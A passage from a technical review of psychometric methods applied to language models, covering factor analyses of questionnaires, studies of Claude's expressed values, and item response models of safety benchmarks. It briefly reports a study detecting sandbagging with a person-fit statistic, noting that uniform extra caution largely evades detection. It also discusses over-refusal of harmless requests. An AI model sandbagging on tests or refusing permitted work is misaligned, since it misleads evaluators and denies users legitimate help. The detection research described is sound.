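Principal component analysis is similar but analyzes all the variance in the items, including the variance unique to each item. The first component of the honesty items would account for 45% of the variance (1.8 out of 4), even though no single dimension can explain their correlations. A large first component is therefore weak evidence for a single underlying dimension.

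### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues conducted the broadest search of this kind across models. They gave 50 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, 45 questionnaires with nearly 1,400 items in total on personality, emotion, thinking style, mental health, values and well-being. Each request contained one item and its answer scale, and the neutral prompt did not say who the respondent was supposed to be.

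Fifty models are far too few to analyse 1,400 items together, and the longest questionnaires would have dominated the result, so the team reduced each questionnaire to one score. They ran a factor analysis on each questionnaire, or a principal component analysis if it had at least as many items as there were models with complete answers. Each model's score was the sum of its answers, weighted by the first factor or component. The team then standardised the 45 scores and ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 scores.

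The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in those scores, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The first is far larger than random scores would produce, and 32 of the 45 questionnaires had correlations with it above 0.5 in absolute value. These included HEXACO and tests of empathy, mindfulness and difficulty regulating emotions.

Reducing each questionnaire to one score discarded much of the variance in the answers. The first dimension explained only about 30% of the variance in the median questionnaire, 23.5% in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and 20.2% in the Schwartz Values Survey, for which parallel analysis had suggested three factors.

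Using one score per questionnaire matters particularly for values because Schwartz's circle takes at least two dimensions to describe. If models differed along both, one score could not represent both differences. The study shows that many questionnaires share a large common component, but it could not have detected separate value dimensions within one questionnaire.

Refusals also affected the scores, because only models that answered every item in a questionnaire contributed to its weights. This left nine models for a standard anxiety inventory and two for a test of coping styles. A model that refuses to report anxiety may be declining to claim an inner life, so those weights come from a nonrandom group of models.

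Some closely related models score far apart on the component. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models. The component accounts for 47.1% of the variance in 45 standardised scores, so its standard deviation is about 4.6 and the two models are roughly two and a half standard deviations apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are even further apart, at 5.52 and −7.54. An auditor could not assume that a model's profile resembles that of another model with nearly the same name.

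Single answers were fairly noisy. Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts, and the models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers to 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915. The researchers then repeated the analysis with a prompt asking models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own processing resembled the human experience in question. The first component explained 41.3% of the variance under this prompt, so its size did not depend much on the neutral prompt.

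### What the component measures

The team named it the Pinocchio dimension. They think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models with high scores tend to endorse statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and models with low scores tend to reject them. The evidence comes from three analyses, some stronger than others.

The weakest analysis used word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to predict how strongly each item would correlate with the component. Items about dizziness, trembling and grief tended to have higher correlations, but the embeddings explained only 6.9% of the variation in these correlations.

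A second analysis compared the neutral prompt with one that asked models to answer as a typical human. If models disagree about an item because some will not claim to have experiences, they should agree more when describing a typical human's. Disagreement fell by about 61% on average, and by especially large amounts for many items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The researchers then scored each model mainly on the items where disagreement fell most, and this score correlated with the component at 0.864. Some correlation was expected, however, because both scores use the same neutral answers.

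For the third, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, including how much an item concerned inner life and how good agreeing with it would make someone look. The researchers could match 289 of the items to a correlation with the component. In a regression with all six properties, inner-life content had a standardised coefficient of 0.233 and social desirability had −0.406. The other four coefficients were not clearly different from zero.

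So a model at the low end of the component, such as GPT-5.4-Pro, tends both to deny inner experience and to give answers that look good. Social desirability has the larger coefficient of the two. The six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variation between items in how strongly they correlate with the component, which is different from explaining 22.1% of the differences between models.

Some of the unexplained variation may come from the answer scales. The ten items with the strongest negative correlations include "I often act on the spur of the moment" and one about being hurt by criticism, which look like claims a high-scoring model should accept. Seven of the ten come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire usually printed with answers numbered from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the researchers kept that numbering, the negative correlations mean that high-scoring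 models agreed with these items, which fits the inner-experience reading.

Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that post-training could have produced the component by teaching models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They admit that a deliberate policy is less likely given the gaps between models from the same developer. Comparing copies of one open model saved before, during and after post-training would be a better test.

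### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied the values in Claude's ordinary responses to users rather than its answers to questionnaires about itself (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the response required judgement as well as facts. They counted any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response as a value. A Claude model read each conversation and identified 3,307 distinct values in total.

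The most common values Claude expressed were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Three-quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. Many depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Claude also often repeated a user's own values, such as expressing "authenticity" when the user did.

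Huang and colleagues sorted the values into five broad groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. These groups are not factors, because the researchers grouped values by similar meaning, and two values in the same group may never appear in the same conversation. The grouping therefore gives no evidence that finding one protective value in a response helps predict whether the response expresses another.

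Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, did look at which values appear together. The team merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339 and sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. They split the sample equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and equally among 20 languages. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation.

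Users ask for different things, and a request for comfort will bring out more warmth than a request for a contract review. The team therefore controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed. They then reduced the labels to four axes:

- Deference or caution: accommodating the user's wishes, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouragement, or accuracy and precision.
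- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: being open about uncertainty, or delivering a polished result.

The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the axes together account for about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If Claude mainly echoes whatever the user values, the controls removed much of that effect before the 15% was calculated.

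The three models differed only slightly. Opus 4.7 was furthest from the mean of all conversations, averaging 0.24 standard deviations towards caution. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.09 in the same direction. These averages imply that the choice of model accounts for roughly 3% of the variation between deference and caution. If positions are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 response would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 response only about 61% of the time.

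The axes therefore mostly describe how Claude's responses differ between conversations. This is closer to variation within an individual than to variation between individuals, a distinction made by Borsboom and colleagues. But each conversation involved a different request, and the controls can only partly correct for this.

Claude's responses also varied by language, leaning most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The company does not know how much of this difference reflects the conversational norms of each language and how much comes from uneven training data.

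One weakness is that Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned the labels, according to The Decoder. A labeller that marks a response as "warm" may also mark it as "encouraging" because the words are close in meaning. Such correlations would partly reflect how the labeller uses these words. Anthropic reviewed some labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining language effects. A stronger check would use labellers from other developers, or have separate labellers judge each value without seeing the other labels.

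Anthropic also notes that the axes match what staff and users already say about the models, for example that Sonnet 4.6 is warm. As The Decoder observes, many of those descriptions come from Anthropic itself, so the match is not independent confirmation. The ends of two axes are not true opposites. Depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution, whereas more warmth usually came with less rigor.

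### Why 47% and 15% cannot be compared

The percentages for questionnaires and conversations are shares of different quantities, and averaging alone can produce a threefold gap between them. The totals for children's honesty showed the same effect, because adding up situations cancels most of what is specific to each. The gap therefore doesn't establish that questionnaires reveal three times as much structure as conversations do.

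Plisiecki and colleagues analysed questionnaire scores, each totalling 5 to 100 answers, whereas Anthropic analysed single yes-or-no labels. For a rough comparison, if a typical score accounts for 30% of the variance in its items, and the first component accounts for 47% of the variance in the scores, then the component accounts for about 14% of the variance in single answers. This ignores any connection between the component and the parts of the answers that the scores leave out, so the true figure could be higher.

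The resemblance between 14% and 15% is a coincidence. The 14% is for a single component, while the 15% is what four axes explain after statistical controls. Plisiecki's team needed no such controls because it asked every model the same questions. The 47% describes differences among 50 models from many developers, while the 15% mostly describes differences among conversations with three closely related models.

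### Value systems from models' own vocabulary

Other studies use the lexical method from personality psychology. The researchers collect the value words that models use and look for dimensions among them, instead of starting with items that psychologists wrote.

Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024) called their version ValueLex in *Beyond Human Norms*. They combined more than 30 models with different sampling settings, such as temperature, and counted each combination as a respondent, for a total of 525. They asked the respondents, using 15 differently worded prompts, for the words that best described their values. This produced 43,884 words, of which 197 were distinct value terms.

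A factor analysis identified words that tended to appear in the same responses. The team then grouped the words further by similarity of meaning and had a language model name the groups. The result was three dimensions:

- Competence, with words such as "accuracy", "efficiency" and "wisdom".
- Character, with "empathy", "kindness" and "patience".
- Integrity, with "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability".

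Unlike Schwartz's values, these dimensions did not conflict with one another. Biedma and colleagues suggest that models lack the personal motives that make achievement conflict with kindness in people. A simpler explanation is that the prompts had models list admirable qualities, which does not require giving any of them up.

Models without post-training provided the most informative comparison. They gave 564 distinct words among only 11,652 in total, a far more varied vocabulary, and the words fell into four groups much like Schwartz's. One such model listed family, happiness, money, health and faith, while a model with instruction tuning listed confidentiality, competence, integrity, objectivity and respect. Post-training had changed what models say when asked for their values, but a word list cannot show whether it also changed how they choose between values.

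Neither new sampling settings nor repeated runs add models, so the effective sample size is much closer to 30 than to 525. Grouping by meaning can also impose its own structure. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) reports that clustering 2,818 trait adjectives by their embeddings produced groups that reflected basic features of the words, especially negativity, more than any recognisable set of traits.

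Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to fix these problems by measuring values in free-form advice. They took texts that models had written, used another model to identify the values behind them, and removed near-duplicates, which left 123 values. For each value, they wrote a question in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to help others when it means giving something up.

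They put all 123 questions to 33 models, each under 21 prompts, which gave 693 respondents. One model broke the responses into short statements, and another scored how far those statements supported or opposed each value. A principal component analysis of the scores gave five dimensions:

| Dimension | Values with high loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity 0.89, empathy 0.89, teamwork 0.87 | 0.96 |
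| Risk-taking | Challenge 0.81, boldness 0.80, stability −0.70 | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | Realism 0.71, order 0.69, responsibility 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | Confidence 0.60, impact 0.53, proactivity 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Rationality | Objectivity 0.71, evidence-based 0.65, logic 0.62 | 0.72 |

Honesty loads on the social responsibility dimension at 0.50 rather than forming its own dimension. Social responsibility therefore explains about a quarter of the variance in honesty scores, so a model's position on it would be a poor guide to the model's honesty.

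The alphas overstate the support for the five dimensions. Ye and colleagues removed some values to obtain clear loadings and reliable dimensions, and social responsibility contains 43 values, including both "equity" and "equality". In a confirmatory analysis of held-out data, the five dimensions had a comparative fit index of 0.68, higher than the 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups but far below the usual threshold of 0.95. The five-dimension model did slightly worse than Schwartz's on another standard measure of fit.

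A more basic difficulty is that this system, meant to replace Schwartz's values for language models, comes largely from respondents that the researchers had prompted to differ on those values. Of the 21 prompts, 19 were value anchors adapted from Rozen and colleagues, one for each of Schwartz's 19 values, one named animal welfare, and one was neutral. It is therefore not surprising that rule-following and risk-taking appeared as dimensions. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with Schwartz's security and −0.72 with conformity, and self-competence correlates at 0.66 with achievement.

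Rationality is the exception, because it was not requested in any prompt and none of its correlations with Schwartz's values reaches 0.5. This makes it the study's best candidate for a dimension missing from human value systems, but it is also the least reliable of the five and is based on only four values.

Ye and colleagues also measured the values of 17 models under neutral prompts on two sets of questions, and each model's two profiles correlated at 0.87 on average. This shows that the ranking of the five dimensions within a model is steady, but not that the differences between models are. If nearly all the models score high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, a model's profile on one set could match another model's profile on the second set about as well as it matches its own.

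Their criticism of ValueLex is partly convincing. They translated its words into Schwartz's categories and found that which words appeared together mostly contradicted his circle. This suggests to them that appearing together in a list is a poor measure of correlation between values. There is good reason to agree, since a model may leave out a value closely related to one it has already listed, such as "precision" after "accuracy". But the mismatch with Schwartz's circle cannot prove this, at least for researchers who argue that models need a value system different from his.

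### Do any factors recur?

Some factors seem similar despite their different names. Warmth, character and social responsibility are all something like care, and rigor, competence and rationality are all something like intellectual care. Caution, one end of an Anthropic axis, is roughly the opposite of risk-taking. The five-factor instrument in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* adds another set of names.

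| Study | Respondents | Scores or labels analysed | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | 45 questionnaire scores | Claims of inner experience, with less socially desirable answering |
| Anthropic | 309,815 conversations with three models | 339 value labels | Deference–caution, warmth–rigor, depth–brevity, candor–execution |
| Biedma and colleagues | 525 combinations of model and setting | Value words in lists | Competence, character, integrity |
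| Ye and colleagues | 693 combinations of model and prompt | Scores for 123 values in advice | Social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence, rationality |

The factors look less alike when individual values are compared across the studies. Accuracy belongs to rigor in Anthropic's axes, competence in ValueLex, and social responsibility in Ye and colleagues' system. Transparency contributes to both rigor and candor in Anthropic's axes, but belongs to integrity in ValueLex and social responsibility in Ye and colleagues' system.

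The relations between dimensions also differ between the studies. Warmth and rigor are opposite ends of one axis in Claude's conversations, whereas social responsibility and rationality correlate positively in the advice study. Both results could be right, because encouragement leaves less room for correction within one conversation, while across models and prompts, whatever makes advice more considerate may also make it more evidence-based. A developer who trained a model to be less warm, expecting it to become more rigorous, would be relying on the first pattern, but neither study tested the effects of training.

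The component from Plisiecki's team has no counterpart in the other three studies. Models rarely discuss whether they feel dizzy when users ask for career advice, so a dimension of claimed experience is unlikely to appear in those conversations. The factors an analysis can find depend on the data researchers collect. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed how agents act and write, and its factors describe style. One separates models that analyse each observation at length from those that move straight to the next tool call, and another reflects the use of words such as "never" and "always".

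Even if the same factors do recur across studies, their structure might come from language. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* reports that the two main axes among trait representations inside Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct are social and intellectual, the same two that psychologists have long found in people's impressions of each other. The paper concludes that other systems trained on human text should converge on the same axes. If so, warmth and rigor could recur because the models that label the responses organise trait words that way, whether or not the responses themselves vary along those lines.

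To judge whether two models share a factor, it helps more to compare loadings on the same items than to compare names. The standard measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two columns of loadings and equals 1 when they are proportional. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) applies it to Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers made between 73 and 89 variants of each, using prompts, examples and further training to bring out particular traits, and ran a separate factor analysis for each model. All three behavioural factors recurred, with coefficients of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the 95th percentile of random data.

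That is much better evidence that the factors recur than a shared name is, and it concerns traits that shift together when someone alters a model. But two of the three models are versions of the same Qwen model, and parallel analysis supported three factors in only two of the three models.

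## Item response models of values and safety behaviour

Factor analysis treats an answer as a point on a continuous scale, but many value and safety tests have only two possible answers. A language model endorses a statement or doesn't, and it helps with a harmful request or refuses. Item response theory (IRT) predicts the probability of each possible answer. It also estimates separate parameters for every item, so researchers can see which items are informative about the dimension being measured.

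### The two-parameter model

A widely used version gives the probability that a respondent endorses an item:

P(endorse) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the dimension. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, the position at which a respondent has an even chance of endorsing it. A statement that only the strictest respondents accept has a high b.
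- a is the item's discrimination, which measures how steeply the probability rises around b.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

If two language models are at θ = 0 and θ = 1 on an honesty dimension, they endorse an item with b = 0.5 and a = 2 with probabilities 0.27 and 0.73. If a = 0.3, the probabilities are 0.46 and 0.54, so an endorsement is almost as likely from either model and provides almost no evidence about honesty. Statisticians measure how informative an item is by its Fisher information, which here equals a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of endorsement. At these two positions, the item with a = 2 is about 35 times as informative, so a test would need about 35 of the weaker items to replace it.

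Discrimination (a) corresponds to a loading in factor analysis. Chen and colleagues explain that cutting a continuous answer at a threshold turns a factor model into an item response model. By the usual conversion, a = 2 corresponds to a loading of about 0.76, and a = 0.3 to about 0.17.

A probability of 0.46 at θ = 0 could mean that every language model at that level endorses the item 46% of the time, or that 46% of them always endorse it and the rest never do. The formula is the same in both cases. A strong item-specific response would also produce low discrimination, so low discrimination doesn't show that answers are noisy.

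### Graded answers and local independence

For agree–disagree scales, researchers can use the graded response model. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* is one of several recent papers to apply it; *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) writes it as

P(answer k or higher) = σ(a(θ − b_k))

Each item keeps a single discrimination but has a threshold b_k for every step up the scale. Subtracting neighbouring probabilities gives the chance of each answer. With a = 2 and thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 2, the results are:

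| Position | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| θ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger than the step before it, and its size can differ between items. A simple average of answers coded 1 to 4 treats all these steps as equal. With only two answer options there is one threshold, and the formula becomes the two-parameter model.

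Both models assume local independence, meaning that answers are unrelated once θ is known. Researchers can therefore multiply the probabilities of individual answers to get the probability of the whole set, which treats each answer as separate evidence about θ. If two items are nearly identical, the same evidence counts twice. The estimate of θ then looks more precise than it is, and the discriminations of both items can be overestimated.

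A common check is the Q3 statistic. Researchers subtract the fitted model's predicted answer from each respondent's actual answer, then correlate the differences for every pair of items. A high value for two honesty items would suggest that they share something besides honesty, such as a setting or a phrase. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports no pair above 0.20 in a survey of people's computer and mobile-device skills.

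### Refusal and agreement in a test of ideology

Language models often decline to answer questions about values, and an analysis has to account for those refusals. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) modelled refusal first and then agreement. They wrote 105 statements on American social and economic issues such as taxation, abortion, gun rights and immigration, and eight experts and peers reviewed them.

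The team tested GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, plus a liberal and a conservative version of each that it made by further training. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in free text. Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

| Version | GPT-3.5, share of refusals | Llama 3.2-1B, share of refusals |
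|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

In the first stage, a two-parameter model predicted whether a response was a refusal. The item with the highest discrimination was "The government should prioritize opportunities for economic growth over economic equality." In the second stage, the team dropped the refusals and fitted a generalised partial credit model to the rest. This model is related to the graded model and predicts the choice between neighbouring answers. Statements about universal access to state-funded healthcare and about free-market incentives best separated left from right. Both original language models scored between their liberal and conservative versions.

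Merging refusal with a neutral answer would have distorted θ. Suppose a model refuses 93 of 100 items and gives strongly left-wing answers to the other seven. If strong answers score −2 or +2 and refusals score 0, its average is −0.14, although every opinion it expressed scored −2. An item response model would make the error worse, because each refusal would count as further evidence of a centrist position and the estimate would have little uncertainty. If refusals also clustered on the same topics, the midpoint scores on those items would correlate, and the dimension would partly measure caution.

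Wachter and colleagues add that a neutral answer is ambiguous even when a person gives it, because the person may be ambivalent, lack information or not want to reveal their opinion.

Dropping refusals assumes that, given θ, whether a model answers is unrelated to the answer it would have given. If a model refuses whenever its answer would be extreme, this method will make it look more moderate than it is.

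The team concludes that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than earlier work claimed. The refusal rates show only that GPT-3.5 seldom took a side when it could answer freely. Its ideology score comes from the remaining 7.4% of responses, or about eight statements per run. The 630 responses to each statement came from only six models, built on two original models. The researchers chose 630 to satisfy a rule of thumb of five respondents per item, but repeated runs of one model do not really meet it.

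The team also created most of the variation themselves, by training liberal and conservative versions using the same psychological account of American ideology that guided the choice of items. High discrimination therefore shows that an item is sensitive to this training, and ordinary models may not differ in the same way. That account separates economic from social conservatism, but the team used a single scale, on which a libertarian model could score as a moderate. Local independence is also doubtful, because the item that best predicted refusal has a reversed version elsewhere in the test that puts equality ahead of growth.

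### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks offer many more respondents. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected responses from 192 language models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. A response scored 1 if it showed the behaviour the benchmark rewards. This was usually refusing a harmful request, but on one benchmark it was answering a harmless request that looks harmful. The scores measure behaviour on tests rather than stated values, and a model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without endorsing any statement about harm.

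The team fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight values of θ. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly, with a root mean square error of approximation of 0.32, when it should be below about 0.06. Two factors explained 69%, with a comparative fit index of 0.88, below the usual threshold of 0.95. Three factors explained 77% and raised the index to 0.97.

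| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | A language model judges them |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure; a trained classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program searches for set phrases |

Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench (correlation 0.89). They were also less willing to answer the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard (about −0.7 for both benchmarks). A developer could therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more of everything. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm.

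The other two factors are less secure because each depends on only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so "truthfulness" is an odd name for what it shares with TruthfulQA. The scoring methods may also explain part of the grouping. A language model judges all four refusal-strictness benchmarks, and both contextual-harm benchmarks are scored by matching set phrases, although the two truthfulness benchmarks use different methods. The match between scoring method and factor may be chance, but models that word their refusals unusually would score badly on both phrase-matching benchmarks, whatever their attitude to contextual harm. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would test whether scoring affects the grouping.

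Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" dimensions as a firm conclusion. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. They also fitted a multidimensional item response model directly to the individual items. One criterion favoured two dimensions, but predictions for held-out models kept improving up to four, with a much smaller gain from adding the fourth. They say the factor names summarise loading patterns and still need validation.

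A single θ for each benchmark can still be useful. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted two-parameter models to six safety benchmarks and found large differences in discrimination between items. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet their θ values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But distinctions near the top depend on very few responses, since a score of 95.7% means 43 failures and 99.9% means one. Across the six benchmarks, θ ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97.

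### Estimates from too few models

Human tests often have thousands of respondents, whereas the safety study had at most 192 models for more than 5,000 items, each with two parameters to estimate. If an item splits the available models perfectly, with every model above some θ passing and every model below it failing, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. A researcher who then picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination will pick many whose estimates are high by chance.

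Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by randomly dividing the models into halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other, and the figure for HarmBench was 38%. The team then regularised the estimates by adding a prior assumption that very high discriminations are rare, so an extreme value needs strong evidence. With this prior, the items kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

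Value questionnaires are usually given to even fewer models, so an item that appears to be the best measure of honesty among 50 models may be ordinary among the next 50. The error in item parameter estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

### Whether one scale suits every model

Even a well-estimated scale may work differently for different groups. An item shows differential item functioning if respondents from two groups with the same θ have different chances of endorsing it. This is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. Chen and colleagues describe a simple test, which adds a term to the formula:

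P(endorse) = σ(a(θ − b) + γx)

Here x is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, and γ is the shift that remains after accounting for θ. With a = 2, b = 0.5 and γ = −1, a respondent at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of endorsing the item if it belongs to the first group and a 50% chance if it belongs to the second. The groups might be models from two developers, or the same models before and after post-training.

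If every item shifted by an equivalent amount, no analysis could distinguish that from a real difference in the groups' average θ. Researchers therefore need anchor items that they have reason to think work the same way in both groups. A raw difference between groups also isn't enough to establish differential item functioning. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compares models' answers to the same items in Chinese and English, but does not call the shifts differential item functioning because it did not adjust them for a latent trait.

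Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did make that adjustment, though for ability tests. They gave about 100 language models translated versions of two benchmarks and used the items whose difficulty varied least as anchors. The instability came from particular items rather than from even shifts across whole languages. Some mathematics items kept almost the same difficulty rank in every language, while the ranks of others varied across most of the range.

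Discrimination was even less stable across languages than difficulty. On average, the ranking of mathematics items by difficulty correlated at about 0.5 between two languages, and the ranking by discrimination at only about 0.1. Arithmetic has the same answer in every language, so there is little reason to expect the rankings to be more stable for statements about family duty or honesty, although the study did not test such statements.

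Person-fit statistics apply a similar check to one respondent at a time. Suppose that, at a model's estimated θ, it should pass an easy item with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. The probability of passing only the easy item is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while that of passing only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, although both results contain one pass. The statistic l_z takes the logarithm of this probability for a whole test, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. A very negative value means that θ is a poor summary of the respondent's answers. A model that condemned every white lie but accepted fraud would probably get such a value on an honesty test.

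Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the person-fit statistic l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model behaves differently because it is being tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on some or all of 196 HarmBench items. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a particular phrase triggered it. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the caution applied to every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher θ. A model's answers can therefore fit the scale well and still not represent how it behaves outside the test.

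Textbook cut-offs for l_z can mislead because, as *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains, l_z does not follow a standard normal distribution when θ is itself an estimate. The safety study avoided this problem by taking its cut-off from the models it had tested. Misfit may also be concentrated in one part of the scale. On medical benchmarks, *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found improbable response patterns mostly among low-ability models, which suggests that the scale described strong models better than weak ones.

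### Answer probabilities and moral items

A yes-or-no answer discards information. A model that gives "acceptable" a probability of 55% and one that gives it 99% will both answer "acceptable" if they always choose the likeliest option. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fit the two-parameter model to the probabilities themselves, a method they call fractional-response IRT. For each answer, they maximise

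q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

where q is the probability that the language model gave to the correct option and P is the value that the two-parameter model predicts. If q can only be 0 or 1, this is the ordinary formula for right and wrong answers, so both kinds of data can go into one analysis. That matters because many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities.

In simulations that began with 100 respondents whose answers were scored right or wrong, adding 50 respondents whose answers were recorded as probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. The gain depends on the assumption that both kinds of data measure the same tendency.

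Takayama and Shimizu applied the method to 6,544 leaderboard entries on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, two of which concern morality. For each subject, they also fitted a single factor to the correlations between items. The last column below gives the typical size of the difference between the observed correlations and those the factor predicts.

| Subject | Mean discrimination | Items with zero discrimination | Variance explained by first component | Error of one-factor fit |
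|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 0.39 | 392 of 895 | 36% | 0.197 |
| Moral disputes | 0.93 | 69 of 346 | 50% | 0.094 |
| High school psychology | 1.87 | 62 of 545 | 64% | 0.070 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.17 | 46 of 100 | 26% | 0.188 |

Moral scenarios had the worst one-factor fit of all 57 subjects, and 44% of its items did not separate stronger from weaker models. The format may partly explain this. Each item describes two actions, and the model must choose which of them, if either, is clearly wrong. A model that tends to answer "neither" will do well when that is correct and badly otherwise, which could cancel out the effect of any common ability. Moral disputes, which covers arguments in applied ethics, came much closer to fitting a single dimension.

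Both subjects score answers against a key, so neither measures a model's own values. A model with a high θ can identify the expected answer but might not act on it.

Probabilities can also make a test look more one-dimensional than right-or-wrong answers do. When Takayama and Shimizu simulated respondents who differed on a single ability, the first component explained 49% of the variance in right-or-wrong answers and 100% of the variance in the underlying probabilities. Nearly all the MMLU data were probabilities, which tend to raise the first component's share, so the 36% for moral scenarios is especially low.

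## How a factor can appear with no value behind it

Researchers who report a value dimension usually cite a large first component, a high Cronbach's alpha and a factor model that fits. All three depend on correlations between answers, and several things besides a shared value can make answers correlate.

### A test that measures only agreement

Suppose many language models rate 20 statements about honesty. Their ratings of different statements are unrelated, except that some models tend to agree with any statement and others tend to disagree. This difference in acquiescence gives every pair of statements a correlation of 0.3.

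The first component weights all 20 items equally because every pair of items has the same correlation. Its eigenvalue is the sum of one row of the correlation table, which is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, where the 1 is the item's correlation with itself. The 20 eigenvalues sum to 20, so the component explains 6.7/20 = 33.5% of the variance.

Cronbach's alpha compares the variance of the total score with the variance it would have if the items were unrelated. For k items:

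alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total)

If the items are standardised, their variances sum to 20. The variance of the total score is 20 plus a covariance of 0.3 for each of the 380 (20 × 19) ordered pairs of items, which comes to 134. Alpha is therefore 20/19 × (1 − 20/134) = 0.90, which most researchers would consider excellent.

We can now reverse ten of the statements, so that agreement indicates less honesty, and rescore the answers to those ten. The models still respond without regard to content, so two items keyed the same way still correlate at 0.3, but an ordinary item and a rescored one correlate at −0.3. There are 180 ordered pairs of the first kind and 200 of the second, so the variance of the total is 20 + 54 − 60 = 14. Alpha becomes 20/19 × (1 − 20/14) = −0.45.

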